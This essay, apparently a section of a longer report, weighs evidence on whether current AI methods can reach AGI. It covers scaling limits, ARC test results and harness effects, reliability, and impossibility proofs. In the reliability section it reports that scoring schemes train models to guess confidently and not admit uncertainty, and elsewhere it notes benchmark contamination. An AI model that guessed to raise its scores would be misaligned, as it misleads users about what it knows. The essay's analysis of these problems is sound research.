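Data may run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion. Two tenfold increases would bring that to 140 trillion, but a third would require 1,400 trillion. Alibaba had already passed the first increase in 2025, when it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past this limit fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate in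 simulations and in the real world. This is most plausible where a program can check the results. But Epoch AI names reinforcement learning environments, along with high-quality text, as a possible bottleneck.

Power is a slower constraint, because companies can build more generating capacity given time and money. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues judged that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They expected a run in 2030 to draw roughly 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors, and saw electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits. On this evidence, scaling could continue at the same rate for several more years, but not for several more decades. Genewein and colleagues themselves accept that the current approach may reach its natural limits by 2030.

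### The rising cost of each gain

Toby Ord thinks the gains will become too expensive before the resources run out. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. OpenAI could raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% by having it do roughly 100 times as much reasoning on each question, or by giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would have to increase about a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

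Companies could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning because it had been a small part of their costs. If it accounts for 1% of the computation in training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord attributes part of the rapid progress after 2024 to the one-off benefit of starting from almost nothing. He has also asked whether the cost of running AI agents is rising along with the length of the tasks they can do. If so, METR's trend would partly reflect increased spending.

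Falling prices partly address this concern. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luke Emberson of Epoch and David Roodman, which found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by an average factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years, so an ability that is very expensive when it first appears can soon be cheap enough to use widely. But Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching the next level, which can rise even while the cost of every earlier level falls.

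Epoch AI also disagrees that the companies had given up on larger training runs. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which some people took as a sign that scaling was no longer worthwhile. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more computation than either. The steep fall in OpenAI's perplexity during 2026 fits that expectation. The fall came from pretraining, so Ord's figures for reinforcement learning did not rule it out. If he is right about reinforcement learning, though, continued progress depends on developers finding a more efficient source of gains each time the current one comes to require too much computation. Reasoning training was one such source, and whatever OpenAI changed in pretraining in 2026 may be another.

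## The abilities that current methods are said to lack

A more efficient source of gains would not be enough if current methods can't teach some abilities at all. Many researchers suspect this. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics tend to name the same missing abilities: learning from little experience, learning after deployment, understanding the physical world, handling unfamiliar problems, and being reliable. Alexandr Wang of Meta disagrees. In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he says that models no longer lack intelligence, but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

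### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, a few hundred thousand times as much.

The training method explains much of the difference. In pretraining, each piece of text changes the weights only slightly, because a large change would damage what the network had learned from other text. A fact therefore usually has to appear many times in training before the network can use it. Reinforcement learning makes even poorer use of experience, because the only feedback on several pages of work on 8,633 is "right" or "wrong".

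Engineers have narrowed this kind of gap before. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned to play Atari video games from about 38 days of play on each, while the human testers had practised for about two hours. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which slightly outscored the human testers on the median game after two hours of play. EfficientZero learned to predict how each game would respond and used those predictions to plan ahead, so it needed less play but more computation per hour of play.

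Language models can also learn a task from their input alone, without any change to their weights. The best measurement of this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. In the more favourable test setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and 52% fewer on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

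That is a good answer to the claim that a machine could not learn something new from as little practice as a person. But the training is still inefficient, which matters most for skills that leave few records and cannot be checked automatically, such as running a particular hospital ward.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment and retaining it, without losing earlier skills. Neural networks are bad at this because of how they are trained. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it quickly forgot the old ones, because training adjusted its weights to reduce the error only on the new sums. Developers avoid this by mixing old and new data, which is practical when a company trains a model but much harder when a million users are each teaching it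 different things.

In a 2025 essay on why he did not expect AGI soon, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he saw no easy way to give models lasting learning. He compared models that save notes to a file to a series of children trying to learn the saxophone. Each child tries once and fails, and the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next child, who has also never played. Patel thought no child would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

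His analogy fits some jobs better than others. Notes are a poor substitute for practice on a saxophone, but they work well for remembering that a client wants invoices in euros. Dario Amodei argued in a 2026 interview with Patel that continual learning may not be a barrier, because models can learn so much from a long input. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* treats carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next as a form of continual learning, and Astra can now do that very well.

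A game is short, however. A person who listens or reads for a 2,000-hour working year, at 150 words a minute, takes in about 18 million words. Inputs of about a million tokens are common in 2026, so software would have to summarise the year drastically, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Some teams in the ARC competitions have let a system adjust its weights to each puzzle's examples before answering, but they discard the changes afterwards.

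Wang's case for optimism is also weakest on continual learning. A new employee picks up "domain-specific know-how" in the first year, and a system that could learn on the job would pick it up too. If developers have to supply it separately for every field, the system still lacks the ability to learn on the job, whether or not Wang calls that ability intelligence.

### LeCun's data comparison

Yann LeCun's main complaint is that language models do not understand the physical world, meaning that they cannot predict what will happen to objects or what an action will do to them. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, because people reveal more physics when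 they write about other things than he had thought.

His argument from quantities of data is more interesting. He compares the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.
- Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun gets 2 megabytes a second by assuming that each of the two million fibres in the two optic nerves carries about one byte a second. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to get through the text, yet a small child has received about twice as many bytes through the eyes. He concludes that text alone will never be enough for human-level intelligence.

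The calculation shows that text is not the only large source of data, and that children do not learn from almost nothing. But this weakens LeCun's point about the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. The user who brought up the teenager's previous 17 years was making the same argument as LeCun's calculation. At the rate used in that calculation, and with about 14 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has taken in roughly 600 terabytes before the first lesson, ten times as much as the language model.

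Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, equal to 2.4 billion tokens of text, and learns very little. Successive images are nearly identical, whereas writers have already left out most of what a reader could guess. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a network can only learn to predict data that has some regularity. That is true, but it means that the total number of bytes doesn't show how much can be learned from them. Children born blind receive almost none of the 115 terabytes but still develop general intelligence, though they do learn about objects by touch.

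The calculation also leaves out what is in the brain at birth. A foal can stand within an hour or two, before it has seen much. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, so evolution's contribution is small in bytes, but it took hundreds of millions of years to accumulate. A machine that lacks it might need far more data than a child does, or a clever design might supply it directly.

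### World models

LeCun thinks the answer is to train networks on video and action without having them predict every pixel. When a car approaches a junction, nobody can predict how each leaf on the trees will move, and a network trained to do so will waste computation or produce a blur. In his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network condenses each scene into a list of numbers, called its representation. A second network predicts the next scene's representation from the present scene's representation and a possible action. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the representation of what actually happened. The representation can therefore omit the leaves but should still include the car.

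The system can make perfect predictions without learning anything useful if the first network gives every scene the same list of numbers. Much of the research on JEPA is about preventing this, for example by penalising representations that vary too little.

To act, the system starts with a picture of the goal. It predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, finds the one that ends closest to the goal, carries out its first action and then plans again. Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. In laboratories it had never seen, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65–80% of the time, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action.

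Sixty-two hours is impressively little robot data, so the result supports LeCun's method. It gives less support to his argument about quantity, because a million hours is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and V-JEPA 2 remained far behind one. On tests of physical understanding that Meta published at the same time, people scored between 85% and 95%, and the best models, including V-JEPA 2, did much worse.

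These results predate LeCun's company, AMI Labs. When it raised its first large funding round in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. Other researchers have had some success with the approach that LeCun rejects. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates a world that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. It learned from video to predict what the user would see next, though even if the world looks right, its physics may still be wrong.

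### Whether cars can drive themselves

LeCun's claim about cars is correct as he worded it. Nobody sells a level-5 car, though some cars are level 4, meaning they need no driver within a limited area or set of conditions.

However, another user quoted by NDTV replied that the label is irrelevant, because superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying paying customers. This is also largely correct. By early 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in American cities. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers on the same kinds of road. The company was assessing its own cars, but the study was peer-reviewed and the underlying crash reports are public. American teenagers have about three times as many fatal crashes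 per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, so 20 hours of practice can get a teenager a licence, but it doesn't make them as safe as an older driver.

The level-4 limits still matter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars met so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation from remote staff piled up, and many of the cars stopped in the road. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses that were letting children off, which a teenager needs to be told only once not to do. The school district in Austin had counted about twenty cases, including several after Waymo tried to correct the problem.

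Waymo's record is therefore evidence against the claim that machines can't drive, but it supports the claim that they learn to drive very inefficiently. It is weak evidence about language models, because Waymo's cars rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and networks trained specifically for driving. LeCun's other comparison, with robots that can't match an 8-year-old, is better supported. His claim that the child can do these things "with no prior training" ignores eight years of practice, but no robot has matched the child after any amount of training.

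### The ARC tests as an experiment on generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle problems that differ from those in training. Sceptics doubt that pretraining produces much of it, because the easiest way to predict familiar text is to store familiar patterns. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts and rules. François Chollet designed the ARC tests to test for generalisation directly, with puzzles that nobody could solve from memory.

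In one kind of puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of small coloured grids. In the left-hand grid of each pair, blue squares are scattered above a grey line. In the right-hand grid, the squares have dropped onto the line. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the result, with every cell correct. The next puzzle has a different rule, such as erasing everything but the largest shape. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has only two to six examples, on grids of at most 30 by 30 cells.

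People find these puzzles manageable but not trivial. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, the average person solved 64% of the first version's public evaluation set. For the second version, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize and his team tested over 400 people in San Diego. As AI Engineer notes in its account of his talk, this showed that each puzzle was solvable by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. In the third version's games, the player has to discover the controls and the goal as well as the rules.

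| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o | Mid-2024 | 5% |
| | o3, early version | December 2024 | 76–88% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Best reasoning models | March 2025 | Below 5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
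| | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Early results supported Chollet. Developers made their language models thousands of times larger between 2019 and mid-2024, but scores on his puzzles barely rose. Then OpenAI's o3 solved three quarters of them, or 88% with about 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, and had also trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet was right that larger pretrained networks would not be enough, but a change in training that took a year or two to develop was enough to solve most of the puzzles.

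Scores on the second version rose in the same way, but faster. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition, which strictly limited computing power, and that the winner scored 24%. Outside the competition, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a system from Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its own answers, at a cost of $30 a puzzle. Half a year later, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, describes scores above 90% on both older tests at negligible cost.

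Success on the first version of ARC may also mean less than it once seemed to. Cognizant's researchers trained a network of only 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles, using a single graphics processor for about four hours, and it solved about 76% of the public set. The network can do nothing else, so it is not generally intelligent. But it scored only about 17% on the second version, so the later tests seem harder to pass with a specialised system.

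### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the third version depend on the number of moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The maximum score is 100%, however few moves the AI makes. If the human reference is 10 moves and the AI needs 100, it scores 1%, not 10%. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is demanding for people too. Someone who needs 40% more moves than the reference scores 51%. People have solved all the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones.

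OpenAI made that estimate while investigating why its model did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A reasoning model works through its options in private text before each move. ARC Prize's harness discarded that text after every move, and once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it discarded the oldest moves too. A person in that situation would have to work out the game again every turn from a list of moves and a few brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

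ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways in September. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored at most 62.7%. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, and Astra scored up to 99.9%, at a lower cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort, 34 points more than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The Standard results are also erratic, with Astra scoring 35% when reasoning effort was set to "none" but 17.5% at "low". This suggests that the Standard score depends heavily on how well a model takes notes.

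The right comparison between the models is Astra's 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though many news reports, including TNW's, compare 99.9% with 7.8%. The higher figure seems fairer for judging whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts settings of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of it. That rule makes sense because Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness researchers had made by hand, scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they did not.

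Chollet also said at the test's launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that passing the test would not mean AGI had arrived. When Astra passed, the foundation kept to both statements, calling the result meaningful progress but declining to call Astra an AGI. It noted that its games are closed, predictable worlds with a definite goal.

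The first ARC test lasted five years, the second little more than one, and the third less than six months. Models may be becoming more general, or companies may be getting better at training for this family of puzzles. In late 2025, staff at ARC Prize noticed a Gemini model using the tests' colour codes in its reasoning without having been told them, so its training data evidently included ARC material. Companies can't train on the hidden games, but they can build thousands of similar ones, which probably accounts for part of the gain. It is less likely to account for all of it, because each hidden game has its own rules and Astra worked out nearly all of them within the number of moves a human takes.

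Press reports are a poor guide to Chollet's current view. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented his remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, but he made it in June 2024, before the first reasoning models. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. In the abstract for a talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he still wrote that large-scale pretraining has "plateaued on true generalization", a narrower complaint that is compatible with the arrival of reasoning models. On 23 October 2026 he opened a research summit. The summit's announcement (ARC Prize, 2026) describes leading systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". He appears to think the industry has moved towards what he was asking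 for.

### Being right nearly every time

Reliability is the ability to do something correctly almost every time, even when the circumstances change slightly. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that if language models proved economically disappointing, the most likely reason would be a lack of reliability, because people would still have to check everything.

LeCun argued the same year that the problem comes from producing text one piece at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 steps it is below 1%. But this assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90%. Reasoning training rewards such corrections, and models now finish tasks far longer than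 LeCun's formula would allow.

Training can also reward unreliable behaviour. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so training on such scores teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the model would average −0.6 points from guessing (0.2 − 0.8) and would do better to abstain. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini almost never abstained and was wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 abstained on about half the questions and answered 26% of the full set wrongly, but got nearly as many right as o4-mini.

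Better scoring would thus remove some errors without a new principle, though whether any training could remove them all is a separate mathematical question. In early 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested the reliability of 14 models, including whether they gave the same result on repeated attempts and coped with reworded instructions. They found that large gains in ability had so far brought only small gains in reliability. Astra is newer, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. A system that fails more than half of such tasks would need close supervision.

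A low success rate matters much less when a program can check the results, because the developer can run many attempts and discard the failures. If a person has to check them, each failure takes up time, and a plausible one may go unnoticed. Unreliability is therefore a much smaller obstacle to AI in mathematics than in accounting.

### Marcus's case for symbols

Gary Marcus traces several of these gaps to a single cause. He thinks neural networks lack a proper way to handle symbols, meaning rules that apply to any input. He illustrated this in the 1990s with a network that learned to copy binary numbers. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given 1111, an odd number, the network tended to answer 1110. A person would see the rule as "output = input", which works for any number. The network had learned to produce each digit separately, and it had learned to always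 write 0 for the last one.

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with explicit rules, stored facts and programs in hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems. In June 2025 he found support in an Apple study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, discs are moved between three pegs, and a few lines of code can solve it for any number of discs. The models solved small towers but failed at around ten discs, which take 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves.

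Critics replied that the same models could write those lines of code, and that writing out a thousand moves without running a program is a strange test of intelligence. Marcus regards this reply as a concession. In a July 2025 essay he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" him, because they did better when they could run programs, and programs are symbols. Proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules, support his argument in the same way.

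Small experiments also support combining neural networks with other methods. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system without a neural network that scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.5% on the contest's own puzzles, where the winner alone had scored 24%. Chollet has proposed a closer combination, described in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, in which a neural network suggests promising building blocks from a growing library and a symbolic search assembles them into a program for each problem.

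So Marcus was right that networks do better with symbolic tools. There is less support for his suggestion that researchers would have to design the symbolic part themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Without the code, it invented a shorthand for its notes, and one plan included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

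If Marcus replied that Astra's notes are symbols too, the same would be true of all writing, and every language model would have been a hybrid from the start. His claim would then be true but would no longer give developers a reason to do anything differently. It would be more informative if he named a task that a hybrid of his own design will manage but a network with an ordinary code interpreter will not. Even if he is right that tools are indispensable, that would not refute the claim that current methods are sufficient, because those methods already include tools.

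Sceptics' specific predictions have often failed while part of the underlying gap remained:

| Gap | What sceptics said would not happen | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | The makers of ARC-AGI-3 expected that AI would not match people's economy of moves in unfamiliar games | Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but training still takes vastly more text than a child hears |
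| Continual learning | Patel did not expect anyone to find an easy way to add lasting learning on the job | Models make good use of notes and summaries, but their weights still don't change in use |
| The physical world | LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object moves with the table under it | Language models answer such questions. Robotaxis carry passengers in limited areas, and no robot matches an 8-year-old |
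| Unfamiliar problems | Chollet said that scaling up language models would not solve his puzzles | Pretraining alone did not, but reasoning models passed all three ARC tests by September 2026 |
| Reliability | LeCun said that models producing text piece by piece could not stay correct over long outputs | Models finish tasks that take people hours, but their consistency has improved only slowly |

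## Arguments that AGI is impossible or cannot be learned

Those sceptics predicted what certain methods would fail to do, and later results could prove them wrong. Other critics claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, or at least cannot be learned from data. If they were right, no trend in perplexity or time horizons would be evidence that current methods can produce AGI.

### Whether minds are too complex to model

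In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their book, first published in 2022, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms carry out mathematical models. A human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and depends on its context. Mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of such a system, however fast the computer.

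The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as watching many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but the typical gambler has 52 pence.

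Developers of machine learning models measure a model's error on the examples they have and expect a similar error in use. This is safe if the new examples come from the same source with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because it keeps producing new situations, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in use.

That is true, but learning can still succeed without a guarantee. A non-ergodic process can also be modelled, since a few lines of arithmetic modelled the gamble completely. A learner that memorised typical levels of wealth would make errors as those levels drifted, but one that learned the two multipliers would remain accurate. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. If so, their argument depends on complexity rather than non-ergodicity, and they give no measure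 of how much complexity makes learning fail.

The usual objection to Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is Deutsch's argument from physics that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. As materialists, they accept that the mind is physical, but they correctly reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also correctly point out that simulating a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles and a description of the environment, which nobody can obtain. However, this second point only rules out copying a brain particle by particle, which the leading AI companies are not trying to do.

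They also argue that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would be no better at predicting an open world. But a person also follows only one path and can't predict the world either, so a machine with only this limitation would be as intelligent as the person it simulated.

They are more convincing against people who cite the universal approximation theorem. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function of this kind.

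### Modelling a system and matching its abilities

A machine might match what a mind does even if nobody can model a mind exactly. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a complex system covers all of inanimate nature, including the atmosphere. Small errors in the starting measurements make detailed weather forecasts nearly worthless after about two weeks. Yet GraphCast, a network that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records and beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 test measures. Both systems model the atmosphere only partially, but they forecast far better than an unaided person.

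Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI can serve limited purposes, such as forecasting. They think open-ended abilities are different, and in 2021 they argued that AI could not emulate dialogue because its contexts and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. A machine might need an impossibly good model of a friend to predict that friend's exact next words, but it can reply sensibly with any one of many acceptable answers. Judges in the Turing test have since taken GPT-4.5 for the human more often than not.

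They also argue that intelligence needs the whole system, since diseases and drugs that disturb part of a brain damage its abilities. But this only shows that the brain relies on those parts, and a system with a different design might not need them, just as a bicycle needs only two wheels although a car can't be driven on two.

The most serious difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith comes from their own definition of intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. The brain is a finite physical object that was never given a complete mathematical model of the world. If it can still cope with novelty, then coping doesn't require such a model. Since brains face the same unpredictable world, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason other than unpredictability why a machine could not do the same.

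They also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that several developers' models had seen solutions in training. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit such leaks, when it was released.

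Leaked solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the drop to 23% comes from longer and harder tasks, and that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

The essay predicts that tests with fresh, hidden material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text that weren't in their training data. Taken literally, this was already false years ago, since almost any paragraph that someone types into a chatbot is new. If the prediction is about unfamiliar kinds of problem, the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 were such a test, and GPT-6 Astra had done very well on them a month before the essay appeared. The essay cites the 2025 Tower of Hanoi study instead.

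Bakshi makes a weaker claim, that scaling alone can't produce AGI. He argues that general intelligence is constrained at separate levels, such as computation, law and economics, and that no level reduces to another, so an advance at one doesn't in itself advance the others. But one change can help at several levels even if unrelated principles govern them. A child who learns to read gets better at following rules and comparing prices, although nobody can derive economics from the psychology of reading. Bakshi does attach five predictions to his account, each with a result that would refute it.

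### The proof that learning AGI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, so some program could in principle behave like a person. But it claims to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

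Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of up to n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance of hitting on a human behaviour by picking at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

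If 4 of 16 possible behaviours would count as human, random picks succeed 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program might need to succeed only 26% of the time. The learning method can also fail often, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink too quickly.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³ for an input of size n. An intractable problem has no such method, even if it is solvable in principle. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2^100 steps. Results like the one claimed here also rest on unproven assumptions related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe.

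The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose difficulty follows from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. A source produces strings of bits, each paired with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver knows that one of these is true and must determine which.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. A solver could feed it the pairs, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting program on fresh pairs. After enough attempts, the method should find a program that does clearly better than a coin flip if a perfect program exists, and never find one otherwise. The method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

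"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system created in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one of its separate abilities, such as language, reasoning or perception. The paper calls systems that seem human "decoys" and says that rigorous tests will expose them.

### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof addresses a different problem from the one van Rooij and colleagues introduce. They introduce a problem about pairs of situations and human behaviour, but their proof allows any pairs that a fast process might generate. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that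 no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which, as Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Guerzhoy's reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

A problem can be hard in general and still have easy cases. Most experts doubt that an ordinary computer can quickly factor every large number, but anyone can see that a thousand-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 10. The proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, because that would require some fact about human behaviour, and the proof uses none.

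Guerzhoy argues that the proof would work equally well for the task of naming the objects in photographs, which networks had learned well enough to win the 2012 image-recognition contest. It would even work for the task of saying whether a picture is brighter than medium grey.

A defender could reply that the proof allows only pairs that a fast process could produce, and that the human mind is presumably such a process. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this restriction important. But fast programs, such as the hash functions used in cryptography, can also produce thoroughly scrambled output, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

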